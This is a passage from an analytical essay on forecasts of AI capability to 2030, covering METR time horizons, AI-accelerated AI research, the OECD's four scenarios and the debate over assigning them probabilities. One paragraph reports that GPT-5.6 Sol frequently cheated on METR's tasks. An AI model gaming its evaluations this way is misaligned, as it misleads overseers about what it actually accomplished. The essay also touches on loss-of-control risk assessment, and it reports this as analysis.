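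No separate score for the undergraduate-level problems had been found by early October 2026. But in September, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated after a model solved nearly all of its research-level problems. Such a model would almost certainly score above 75% on the undergraduate-level problems. The experts' median forecasts were therefore probably too low, and models may have reached the level forecast for 2030 about four years early.

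This is one result from mathematics, an unusually favourable field because answers are easy to check. The report notes that experts disagree about whether the gains will carry over to subjects such as law. For science, the report relies on GPQA Diamond, where leading models already score above PhD-level experts, and on unspecified trend extrapolations that suggest research-level performance in specialised fields within a few years. The science forecast has much weaker support than the software trend, because answering exam questions is only a small part of research.

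Experts in the same survey expected deployment of autonomous vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance. Even a correct forecast of test scores would not establish how soon people could use the capability.

### Whether AI will speed up AI research

All these projections assume that progress follows a trend. The report's fastest path depends partly on AI systems speeding up AI research, which could make the trend steeper. *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two views of AI's role in AI research. Some observers think fully automated AI research is coming and could rapidly accelerate progress, while others see AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use.

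The report's only probabilities for such an acceleration come from a pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, estimated how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

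Growth of 15x a year shows how much this would take. Six years at that rate multiply effective compute by about 11 million. Fitting the same growth into two years requires about 3,400x a year. If the time horizon kept pace, its doubling time would fall from seven months to 2.3, and a half-hour horizon would exceed 600 hours within two years. (These figures are illustrations and come from neither METR nor the report.)

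The experts gave rapid acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Both groups then gave estimates for a scenario in which AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Bengio and colleagues write that the estimates rose to 18%, but this is only the superforecasters' figure. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Even in this scenario, neither group thought rapid acceleration was likely.

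Most experts did think such an acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements after pre-training, and neither thought a large acceleration in physical compute was likely.

METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, the experts were not representative of the field, and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. As of early October 2026, the deadline is also less than three months away, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. Acceleration that began in late 2027 could still transform AI by 2030, but it would come too late to count in this study.

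For empirical evidence, the report cites a benchmark on which AI agents beat humans "at two-hour tasks" but do worse "at eight-hour tasks". This is almost certainly METR's RE-Bench. Each of its seven machine learning engineering tasks gives people and AI agents a working but imperfect solution, a computer with up to six H100 chips and a way to score their progress. The report's description is misleading, because Kwa and colleagues rate all seven as eight-hour tasks. The two figures must refer to how long participants were given to work on the same problems. AI agents make faster progress at first, but people gain more from extra time.

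That pattern fits the general finding that AI systems struggle to keep long projects on course. But a score above human performance on RE-Bench would hardly have changed the estimates of the forecasters in the pilot study, because many of them already expected AI systems to master it by 2027. A month-long project requires researchers to choose a question and notice when an approach isn't working, and RE-Bench doesn't really test either skill.

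### Evidence from 2026

An experiment in July 2026 came closer to real research. AI agents worked on questions from unpublished machine learning papers and handled the engineering themselves. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' two papers and clearly rejected both. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, persisted with approaches that had failed, and showed little creativity in responding to shortcomings in their research design. They also lost track of instructions and resources. A second model with a different setup failed in the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, but the failures are in the parts of research that time horizons and RE-Bench barely measure.

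AI systems can speed up research without doing all of it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. In METR's research notes, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual researchers at the company have become more than twice as productive from coding agents alone. However, producing more code doesn't necessarily lead to better models.

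Doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by less than a factor of two. Suppose half of a project's duration is spent waiting for large experiments, and AI tools make the other half twice as fast. The project then takes three-quarters as long, a speed-up of about 1.3x. The 2026 report similarly notes that it can take a long time to find out whether an algorithmic improvement has worked. Faster coding may also create more demand for experiments, which would make the supply of compute a tighter limit.

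*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such effects could become self-sustaining. Its answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. As a simplified example, suppose a 1% gain in AI capability raises research output by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in research output improves capability by 1.2%. The product is 0.6, so an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, adding up to 2.5%. If the product were above one, each gain would be larger than the last, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

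Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for this but appear to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Even if it is right, weaker loops can still multiply progress, as the example shows, so the estimate doesn't rule out a threefold acceleration. But it counts against the idea that a runaway process had already begun by September 2026.

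In June, METR reached a compatible conclusion about a single model, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR could not use the time-horizon results, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is not very good evidence that this model hasn't broken from it. Kwa's eight-parameter model, in METR's notes from February 2026, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That is after the report's horizon, but a date from such a simple model could easily be wrong by several years.

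The companies hold much of the best evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR has since proposed a way for developers to share such evidence. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing how much automation is speeding up a company's own progress, a quantity that neither RE-Bench nor a time horizon measures.

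## The four scenarios for 2030

The software trend and the expert forecasts leave a wide range of outcomes open for 2030. The 2026 report describes that range through four scenarios from the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published on the same day as the report, 3 February 2026. The report shortens the scenarios and omits most of what would make them testable: scores for nine capabilities, projected task lengths, and arguments for and against each scenario.

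### How the OECD built the scenarios

The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit led the work. Strategic foresight is a set of methods for planning for several possible futures instead of predicting one. The team reviewed evidence available up to October 2025, listed trends and uncertainties, interviewed nine experts and wrote the scenarios, which a larger OECD expert group then reviewed. Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated the trend in task lengths, mainly to make the scenarios more concrete. Their working paper doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

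The interviewers asked the nine experts what the best AI systems would reliably do in 2030, what those systems would still be unable to do, and how much human involvement they would need. Eight of the experts worked at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none came from a company that builds frontier models. The nine included Bengio and Stuart Russell, who is one of the Safety Report's senior advisers. Several of the report's writers, including Clare and Prunkl, also contributed to the discussions behind the paper. Because of this overlap, the report's use of the scenarios is not an independent endorsement of them.

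The experts expected capabilities in 2030 to be in line with the two middle scenarios, "slows" and "continues", but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI systems could be well beyond human ability by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

Hobbs and colleagues use "plausible" in a weak sense, to mean that the evidence is "insufficient to discount" a scenario, and they set no threshold and assign no probabilities. They count superintelligence, in which AI systems exceed the most capable people at most or all tasks, as one of their eight plausible variants, so the paper's range extends further than the four scenarios in the 2026 report. At the low end of the range, the paper's own case against a stall is fairly strong. Past trends suggest that some useful new algorithms will appear within five years, and even disappointing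 returns from scaling would probably bring small gains.

The same evidence can also support different scenarios. On LMArena, where people compare answers from different models, users didn't prefer GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o, which looks like a slowdown. But GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, which looks like continued progress. Some of the consulted experts suggested that most users don't ask questions hard enough to show the difference. Users also missed GPT-4o's warmer tone, so their preferences are a poor measure of ability.

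### The nine capability scales

To describe what AI systems can do, the team used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 is roughly human level. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. AI reaches a level only when it performs robustly and reliably there. Some abilities, such as creativity and social interaction, lack formal tests, so experts rely on their own judgment for those.

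| Capability | Late 2024 and "stalls" | "Slows" | "Continues" | "Accelerates" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
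| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning, including knowing what one doesn't know. All the scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

The baseline is out of date. Hobbs and colleagues label the changes as "from 2025", but the OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, before reasoning models spread through the industry in 2025. The "stalls" scenario therefore describes the best systems of 2030 as similar to those of 2025 but gives them the scores of 2024 systems. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* says the ratings need updating for 2025 systems and promises new ones in early 2026, too late for the scenarios.

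The levels are also coarse. The "slows" and "continues" scenarios have the same score for social interaction, although systems in the first manage only simple exchanges with several people and those in the second maintain lasting relationships. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a step from 3 to 4 can mean quite different things on different scales, and adding up the scores wouldn't help.

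### What each scenario describes

The table combines the OECD descriptions with the shorter versions in the 2026 report.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What leads there | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but need detailed instructions and review. They still invent facts, lose track of long tasks and lack robust memory. Robots manage simple tasks in tightly controlled settings. | Larger training runs and reasoning training stop paying off, or investment or computing resources fall short. No major new method appears. | Passenger aircraft speed, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and levelled off at about 500 knots |
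| Progress slows | They are useful assistants for clearly scoped tasks of hours or days. They remember key facts but struggle to learn new skills. Robots work mostly in places such as laboratories and warehouses. | Existing methods mature, and reasoning generalises less well than developers hoped. Lower returns and shortages of energy, data or hardware slow further scaling. | Antibiotic discovery, which flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had made the easier finds |
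| Progress continues | They are expert collaborators that complete many month-long digital projects under high-level direction. They learn on the job to some extent, and robots handle some complex tasks outside controlled settings. | Compute and data grow without hitting major limits before 2030. Developers overcome many present weaknesses by extending current methods or finding new ones. | Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades |
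| Progress accelerates | They match or surpass people at cognitive work, set about broad goals on their own and revise them as circumstances change. They learn continuously. Robots do complex work in many industries but mostly still lag behind people. | Scaling continues or speeds up, researchers make major breakthroughs, and AI contributes more and more to AI research. | DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

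All four scenarios assume that different capabilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, with physical skills behind cognitive ones. Eight variants relax this assumption. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems get much better at creative work and at monitoring their own reasoning but are still limited by memory. A variant like this may describe 2030 better than any of the main scenarios, because AI progress has been uneven so far. The shortened versions of the scenarios in the 2026 report omit the variants.

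The scenarios don't cover every possibility. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. This path would have the same causes as "stalls" but end with more capable systems, perhaps like those in "slows".

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* divides the range differently. It sorts five scenarios into three groups, according to whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and has no separate group for a stall. It also covers how widely people will use AI and whether nations will cooperate on it. The OECD scenarios mention such factors mostly as possible causes and largely leave out the consequences for society.

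### One month-long project in four versions

Suppose a company wants to replace its billing software, a job that would take an experienced engineer a month. (This example is not from either document.) The engineer has to learn how the old software works, ask the accounts department about unwritten exceptions, write and test the new version, and move the customer records to it.

In "stalls", an AI system writes individual functions and tests in minutes, but the engineer has to divide the work into small tasks, explain the company's rules each time and check the results. In "slows", the engineer can hand over larger pieces, such as the whole module that calculates tax, and the system can find and correct many of its own errors. It can keep notes on the company's rules, but it doesn't get better at working with this software over the month unless someone trains it further.

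In the "continues" scenario, the engineer sets the objective and the limits, for example that no customer may receive two bills. The system does most of the remaining work, including asking the accounts department about the exceptions. In the "accelerates" scenario, nobody needs to assign the project. A system responsible for the company's finances could notice that the billing software is causing errors, propose a replacement, and change the plan if the company decides to sell that part of the business.

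Hobbs and colleagues put rough numbers on these differences. They start from a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes for software tasks, which doubles every seven months. In "stalls" it doubles once and stops. In the other scenarios, each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before, and the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$T_n = 7 \times \frac{r^n - 1}{r - 1} \text{ months}$$

The "slows" scenario uses $r = 1.3$ and the "accelerates" scenario uses $r = 0.9$. In "continues", every doubling takes seven months, so $T_n = 7n$. Eight doublings take 56 months, from late 2025 to mid-2030, and bring the horizon to about 35,000 minutes, which the paper gives as 24 days.

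These days are 24 hours long, since the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. METR's task lengths measure working time, so 24 days means 576 hours of work, or nearly three and a half months at 167 hours a month. The table converts all four projections and uses METR's fitted curve to estimate how often an AI system would complete the billing project. The last two columns are not from the OECD.

| Scenario | 50% horizon in mid-2030, as stated | In hours of work | Chance of completing a 167-hour project |
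|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4 hours | 4 | 2% to 5% |
| Slows | 2 days | 48 | 22% to 27% |
| Continues | 24 days | 576 | 73% to 78% |
| Accelerates | more than 1 month | more than 730 | more than 76% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the billing project is far longer than any task the curve is based on. The project also depends on unwritten rules and other people's answers, so the real chances would probably be lower. The OECD describes the systems in the "continues" scenario as completing month-long projects "with high reliability", but by the calculation in the table, about one project in four would fail.

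The choice of success rate also explains why the 2026 report gives two different task lengths for 2030. In its key information, the report projects software tasks of "multiple days" if progress stays at the current rate, while its "continues" scenario describes projects of a month. The first figure comes from the 80% horizon and the second from the OECD's extrapolation of the 50% horizon, so the difference does not mean that "continues" assumes faster progress than the current trend. Extending the report's half-hour starting point to mid-2030 gives about 105 hours at 80% success. The OECD's 576 hours is between five and six times that, which is within the usual gap between the two horizons.

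### How the earlier steps enter

The four scenarios include the projections of compute, efficiency and physical limits as qualitative conditions, without specifying an amount of compute in FLOP, a rate of efficiency gain or a power supply in gigawatts. "Continues" assumes that compute and data can keep growing, as the analysis of power, chips and data suggests. "Slows" assumes that some of the limits on power, chips and data matter sooner. "Stalls" assumes that developers hit hard limits on scaling or that more scaling stops helping.

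The projected growth in inputs therefore doesn't determine the scenario. If training compute grows 3,000-fold by 2030 but the larger models are hardly better, the result is still "stalls", and Hobbs and colleagues explicitly allow for a stall with high investment. "Continues" could also happen with less compute, if researchers find enough new algorithms. To calculate the scenarios from the inputs, the OECD would have needed a reliable formula for converting effective compute into capabilities, which nobody has.

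Unlike the input projection, the scenarios allow for feedback, through investors in the "slows" scenario and through AI research in the "accelerates" scenario. The strength of this feedback is also a matter of judgment. The paper's reasons to doubt a strong effect on research include a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found a 26% gain.

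Reasoning training is the input most directly linked to a scenario. OpenAI claimed that it used ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as o1's, and it released the two models four months apart. This growth can't last, because compute for reasoning is part of the total training budget. Once it makes up most of that budget, it can only grow as fast as the total, at about 4x a year. Hobbs and colleagues expect developers to reach that point in 2026, and use this as an argument for a stall. From this argument, we can estimate when one source of progress may weaken, but not how much weaker the resulting models would be.

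### What the historical analogues add

The analogues make the four shapes easy to picture. A policymaker who finds a plateau hard to imagine after several years of rapid progress can think of aircraft. The analogues also show that each shape has a precedent in the history of technology. However, the OECD gives each analogue only a sentence or two, and some are more apt than others.

Aircraft speeds levelled off because drag rises rapidly near the speed of sound, which made faster aircraft impractical for most passenger travel. Concorde later flew passengers at twice the speed of sound, so the limit was partly one of cost. AI could plateau for a similar reason if better models are possible but too expensive to sell. But nobody has found an equivalent of the sound barrier for AI, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a plateau at any particular level.

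Antibiotics fit the "slows" scenario better, since it also assumes that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. But the number of new antibiotics measures how often researchers succeed, while the scenario concerns how good the resulting systems are. A few large discoveries could improve AI more than many small ones.

Moore's law shows that exponential growth can last for decades, but it gives only limited support for AI keeping up a pace more than three times as fast. Five decades of doubling every two years is 25 doublings, while the "Continues" scenario requires eight doublings of the time horizon in less than five years.

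DNA sequencing is the least fitting analogue. The OECD measures the cost efficiency of sequencing, which resembles algorithmic efficiency more than a growing range of abilities. New sequencing methods drove the improvement, so the analogue illustrates the breakthroughs in the "accelerates" scenario. But the scenario also relies partly on AI systems helping to build their successors, which has no equivalent in DNA sequencing.

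The OECD chose each analogue after its outcome was known, to fit a shape it already had in mind, and this matters more than any single mismatch. Someone watching aircraft speeds in 1955 would have seen a steep rise and could have predicted any of the four paths. Four examples chosen this way can't show which path is more common. That would require collecting many technologies at a comparable stage and counting what happened next.

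### The scenarios against late-2026 systems

The "Stalls" scenario already looks wrong for software. Doubling the OECD's starting horizon gives a plateau of about 4.6 hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, so a model had probably reached the plateau before the paper came out. That margin is small, but by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The later figure comes from METR's new tasks, but doubling GPT-5's horizon on those tasks still gives a plateau of only about seven hours.

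AI has progressed further still in mathematics. In the "stalls" scenario, systems can do some university-level mathematics in 2030, and in the "slows" scenario, they reason at the level of researchers in structured fields. In September, Epoch AI declared the research-level tier of FrontierMath saturated, which suggests that the best models already match the "slows" description in this one subject, at least on set problems.

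Other features of the two lower scenarios still fit, including unreliability. In METR's March 2026 research note, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated frequently on METR's tasks, so a user has to check how the model got its answer as well as whether the answer works. The AI agents' failures in the July research experiment resemble the OECD's description of "stalls", in which AI systems struggle to stay coherent on long or complex tasks. This weakness seems much smaller on well-defined software tasks, so late-2026 systems probably belong in different scenarios depending on the type of work.

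Continual learning, the ability to build up skills through use, is harder to assess. Hobbs and colleagues found in 2025 that deployed systems could consult notes and keep a long text in context, but generally gained no new skills from everyday work. METR's time horizons don't measure this because each task is separate, so the best models could improve a great deal on them without learning anything from one task to the next.

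Bengio and colleagues report that AI models for controlling robots still do poorly with unusually shaped objects and unexpected events. Mathematics and software scores don't measure whether that has changed since. In both of the lower scenarios, continual learning and physical skills remain weak in 2030, so these weaknesses can't be used to tell "stalls" from "slows". They would count against "continues" only if they lasted almost until the end of the decade.

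It is also too early to tell the three growth scenarios apart by time horizon. Twelve months after the OECD's starting point, its formula gives a 50% horizon of about 6.7 hours for "slows", 7.5 for "continues" and 7.9 for "accelerates". These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. Adjusting the highest figure for METR's new tasks raises it to about 12 hours, which is still less than Mythos Preview's 16. Mythos Preview's longer horizon doesn't mean that the world is on the "accelerates" path, because all three curves start with a doubling time of seven months, which was probably too long for the period since 2024.

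A faster starting rate would also make the upper boundary less clear. If the horizon doubled every four months without any acceleration, it would reach about 37,000 hours by mid-2030, or nearly 19 years of work. The OECD records anything above a month as "more than 1 month" because it thinks the measure isn't meaningful beyond that length. Steady growth at the recent pace would therefore give the same result for software as "accelerates". Hobbs and colleagues call their own 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary". The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30% acceleration and in 2034 with 3%.

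Task lengths in other fields don't separate the scenarios any better. For autonomous driving, the projected time between human interventions is one day in both "continues" and "accelerates". For PhD-level science questions, the paper gives a longer task length for "slows" (more than a month) than for "continues" (one month). This must be a mistake, because the OECD's starting point and doubling time for science would put "continues" far past a month too.

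For the company with the billing project, the most important differences would be how much direction a system needs and whether it learns on the job. These are also the hardest to measure. The higher levels of the OECD scales often lack formal tests, and the OECD planned to hold a first workshop on new tests in 2026 and start developing them in 2027. Until these tests exist, placing a system between "continues" and "accelerates" will depend largely on expert judgment.

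## Why the scenarios carry no probabilities

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible by 2030, but they don't rank them by likelihood or explain how likely an outcome has to be to count as plausible. The key information at the start of their section says there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

The OECD paper is more explicit. Hobbs and colleagues write that they assign no probabilities because the course of AI is so uncertain and doing so accurately would be difficult. They want the scenarios to inform policy discussions rather than serve as predictions, and they advise policymakers to consider the full range.

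### Stated and unstated reasons

Uncertainty is therefore the only reason either document gives for leaving out probabilities. Bengio and colleagues present the lack of consensus as a finding about experts, though many readers will mistake it for another reason.

The experts in the OECD's nine interviews differed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions, which supports the claim of uncertainty. But the interviews were unlikely to produce probabilities, because none of the eight questions that Hobbs and colleagues list asks for one. The larger expert group that reviewed the draft scenarios could have divided 100 points among the four to show how likely each was, but the paper mentions no such exercise.

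Other likely reasons have to be inferred. One is that the four scenarios leave gaps, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Before assigning probabilities, someone would have to draw boundaries between the scenarios and decide where mixed paths belong.

There may also be a political reason. A figure such as 20% for "accelerates" would probably become the most quoted number in the 2026 report. Governments and companies comment on the drafts and would have good reason to argue over the figure. Readers could also take a high probability of rapid progress as a call for regulation, which would be awkward because the report avoids recommending specific policies.

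### The case for leaving them out

There is no accepted method for calculating the probability of each scenario. Extending a trend gives a date for reaching a capability, but not the chance that the trend will hold. A model of AI progress can give a probability, but only after its builders have assumed how strongly AI will speed up research. Surveys don't need such a model, but respondents' judgments differ widely.

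*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. A single average hides that disagreement. An average of 20% could mean that everyone said 20%, or that half the experts said 2% and the other half said 38%. Publishing the individual forecasts would largely solve this problem, so it is a stronger reason to avoid a single probability than to avoid probabilities altogether.

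The report's contributors disagree too. Tom Davidson, a member of the writing group, has studied how AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Sayash Kapoor, another member, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have jointly argued that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. A single agreed probability could be a compromise that neither side believes. The writers could have given separate, anonymous estimates, but they were not chosen to represent the field, and readers might have given the estimates too much weight.

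The UK government also left likelihoods out of its *AI Scenarios 2030* and explained why more fully. It argues that under deep uncertainty, people don't even know the range of possible outcomes, and more data or calculation won't settle the matter. Scenarios still let a department test how a policy would perform under conditions it hadn't expected. If a plan for responding to AI-enabled cyberattacks would fail under rapid AI progress, the department should know that, whether the chance of such progress is 10% or 40%.

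This is a good argument for testing plans without probabilities. It works less well when a government is deciding what to fund, because few budgets cover every measure that would be useful in some scenario.

### What a reader's own weights do

Suppose a measure costs £60 million now. It will save £100 million if AI progress continues or accelerates, and nothing otherwise. The measure is worth buying if

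$$p > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{saving}} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%$$

where $p$ is the combined probability of "continues" and "accelerates". A reader who gives all four scenarios the same weight gets 50% and rejects the measure. Another reader gives 10% to "stalls", 25% to "slows", 45% to "continues" and 20% to "accelerates". That reader gets 65% and buys it. (The example and the weights are illustrations and come from neither document.)

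Sometimes the choice of weights makes no difference to the decision. A second measure might cost £100 million and prevent a loss of £1 billion, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the probability of acceleration is above 10%, and both readers put the probability well above that. A policymaker facing this decision needs only some assurance that the probability is above 10%, not an exact figure. Calling the scenario "plausible" doesn't give that assurance, because the word could also describe a probability below 10%.

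If every scenario gets equal weight, the probability of each outcome depends on how the future was divided into scenarios. The UK government has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off, so equal weights would make a slowdown twice as likely as a takeoff. Equal weights can still seem neutral, and the layout of the 2026 report encourages them because each scenario has a box of roughly the same size.

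| What gets equal weight | Stalls or slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OECD's four scenarios | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The UK's five scenarios | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The UK's three trajectories | 33% | 33% | 33% |

All three rows reflect the same ignorance, yet the chance that progress at least continues ranges from 50% to 67%. The number of UK scenarios in each group was never meant to show how likely that group is. For the original set, experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

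Choosing which scenarios to include is also a kind of weighting. The UK set has no plateau scenario, and one of its key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. A reader who relies on the UK scenarios in effect gives a plateau no weight, while one who relies on the OECD's may give it 25%, and neither document justifies either figure.

### Whether the range can be wrong

Almost any result in 2030 will fall somewhere between the OECD's stall and its superintelligence variant, so the set as a whole risks very little. Probabilities would expose their authors to error, and one common way to measure that error is the Brier score:

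$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to scenario $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the scenario that happens and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Equal weights score 0.75 whatever happens, while the second reader's weights can do better or worse:

| What happens by 2030 | Equal weights | Weights of 10, 25, 45 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Slows | 0.75 | 0.82 |
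| Continues | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Accelerates | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The second reader scores better than equal weights only if progress continues. Even if that reader's probabilities were exactly right, the expected score would be 0.69, a small improvement on the 0.75 from equal weights. Forecasters need many questions with earlier deadlines to build a useful record.

One such record is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compares a year's predictions with the results. Forecasters as a group overshot, but the author argues that this shouldn't change their views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Scoring short-term predictions can therefore provide some evidence about the long-term views behind them, but it is limited because a person can expect high scores and still think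 that benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have also debated whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It assigned them no probabilities and said there was no single most likely or "best-guess" scenario.

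The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001). He argued that policymakers need to know how likely a danger is to decide how much to spend on avoiding it. He warned that if the experts who built the scenarios wouldn't estimate the odds, less qualified users would do it for them, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

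Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* the same year. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to see how often people choose coal over solar power. Emissions depend on choices societies have yet to make, and in their view expert guesses about those choices would give a false impression of knowledge.

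Schneider's worry came true within eleven weeks. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), Wigley and Raper quoted the IPCC's refusal to name a most likely scenario and "therefore" assumed that all 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They combined these with probability distributions for four other uncertain factors, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and ran a climate model 109,375 times. The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper put the 90% interval at 1.7°C to 4.9°C and the chance of exceeding 5.8°C at 0.6%.

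That was useful because the IPCC's range alone did not show how unlikely its upper end was. But it depended partly on the equal weights, which were used for lack of evidence. Wigley and Raper said this assumption needed further investigation. They suspected that the highest emissions were less likely than the rest, partly because governments would act against ozone pollution. Dessai and Hulme (2001) also worked with probabilities. In *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios*, they ran simulations with randomly drawn inputs on a preliminary version of the scenarios.

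AI scenarios differ from the emissions scenarios in several ways, most of which weaken the case for leaving out probabilities. The emissions scenarios described a world without climate policy, so a reader could reasonably say that their likelihood depended on governments. Whether larger training runs keep producing better models is mostly a technical question that governments cannot decide, although regulation and investment affect how soon anyone finds out. AI scenarios also cover a much shorter period. Forecasters can check a prediction for 2030 in a few years and correct themselves along the way, whereas nobody who assigned probabilities in 2001 will see the climate of 2100.

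Assigning probabilities is in one respect harder for AI than for climate. Wigley and Raper had measurable emissions and a physical model that converted them into degrees of warming. The AI scenarios describe the outcome itself, and much of what separates them, such as how well a system learns on the job, has no agreed measurement. Grübler and Nakićenović's point about repeated trials also applies fully to AI, since the technology has only one history.

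### Where the 2026 report leans

Bengio and colleagues call the scenarios "plausible" but don't treat them quite evenly. In the executive summary, they call the path to 2030 uncertain but say that "current trends are consistent with continued improvement". In the key information, they say that trends since January 2025 suggest capabilities will keep improving. Later, they describe developments since the 2025 report as largely consistent with the rapid progress outlined there.

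These statements count mainly against "stalls". They favour "continues" less than they seem to, because capabilities also improve in "slows". The scenario descriptions favour "continues" slightly more. Bengio and colleagues note that that scenario's assumptions about compute and data match current estimates of how far growth could go. They give no such support for the energy and data shortages in "slows", and elsewhere they judge that power and chips will probably not stop the growth before 2030.

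They also leave out the expectations of the OECD's experts, which matched the two middle scenarios. Nine people are too few to support a probability, but their expectations give a rough ranking, which the section on 2030 could have reported in one sentence. The ranking doesn't contradict the claim of little consensus, because experts can disagree about which of the two middle scenarios is likelier and still agree that the scenarios at either end are less likely.

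Bengio and colleagues do use probabilities elsewhere. They quote 50% forecasts for mathematics scores and estimates of 8% to 20% for a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Asking about a threefold acceleration is close to asking whether the main route to "accelerates" will occur. Since they quoted a sample of 18 forecasters on that question, it is hard to see why a larger survey on whole scenarios would have been unacceptable, provided they explained its limits.

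### Forecasters who give numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute had run such a survey before the report's evidence cut-off, asking its panel to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, gave 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Bengio and colleagues appear to have used the same survey for their mathematics and electricity forecasts, but they don't mention this question.

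One reason for caution is that the experts were predicting a vote, so their percentages aren't quite probabilities. A reader pointed this out under the post, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. In the corrected version, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that the world looks most like the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will, even though the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance.

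The panel's options also differ from the OECD's scenarios. "Rapid" is fairly close to "accelerates", since it includes AI that outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks or days. "Slow" describes a useful assistant, much like the OECD's "slows", but the panel had no option for a stall, so the 28% can't be split between the OECD's two lower scenarios.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* published the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

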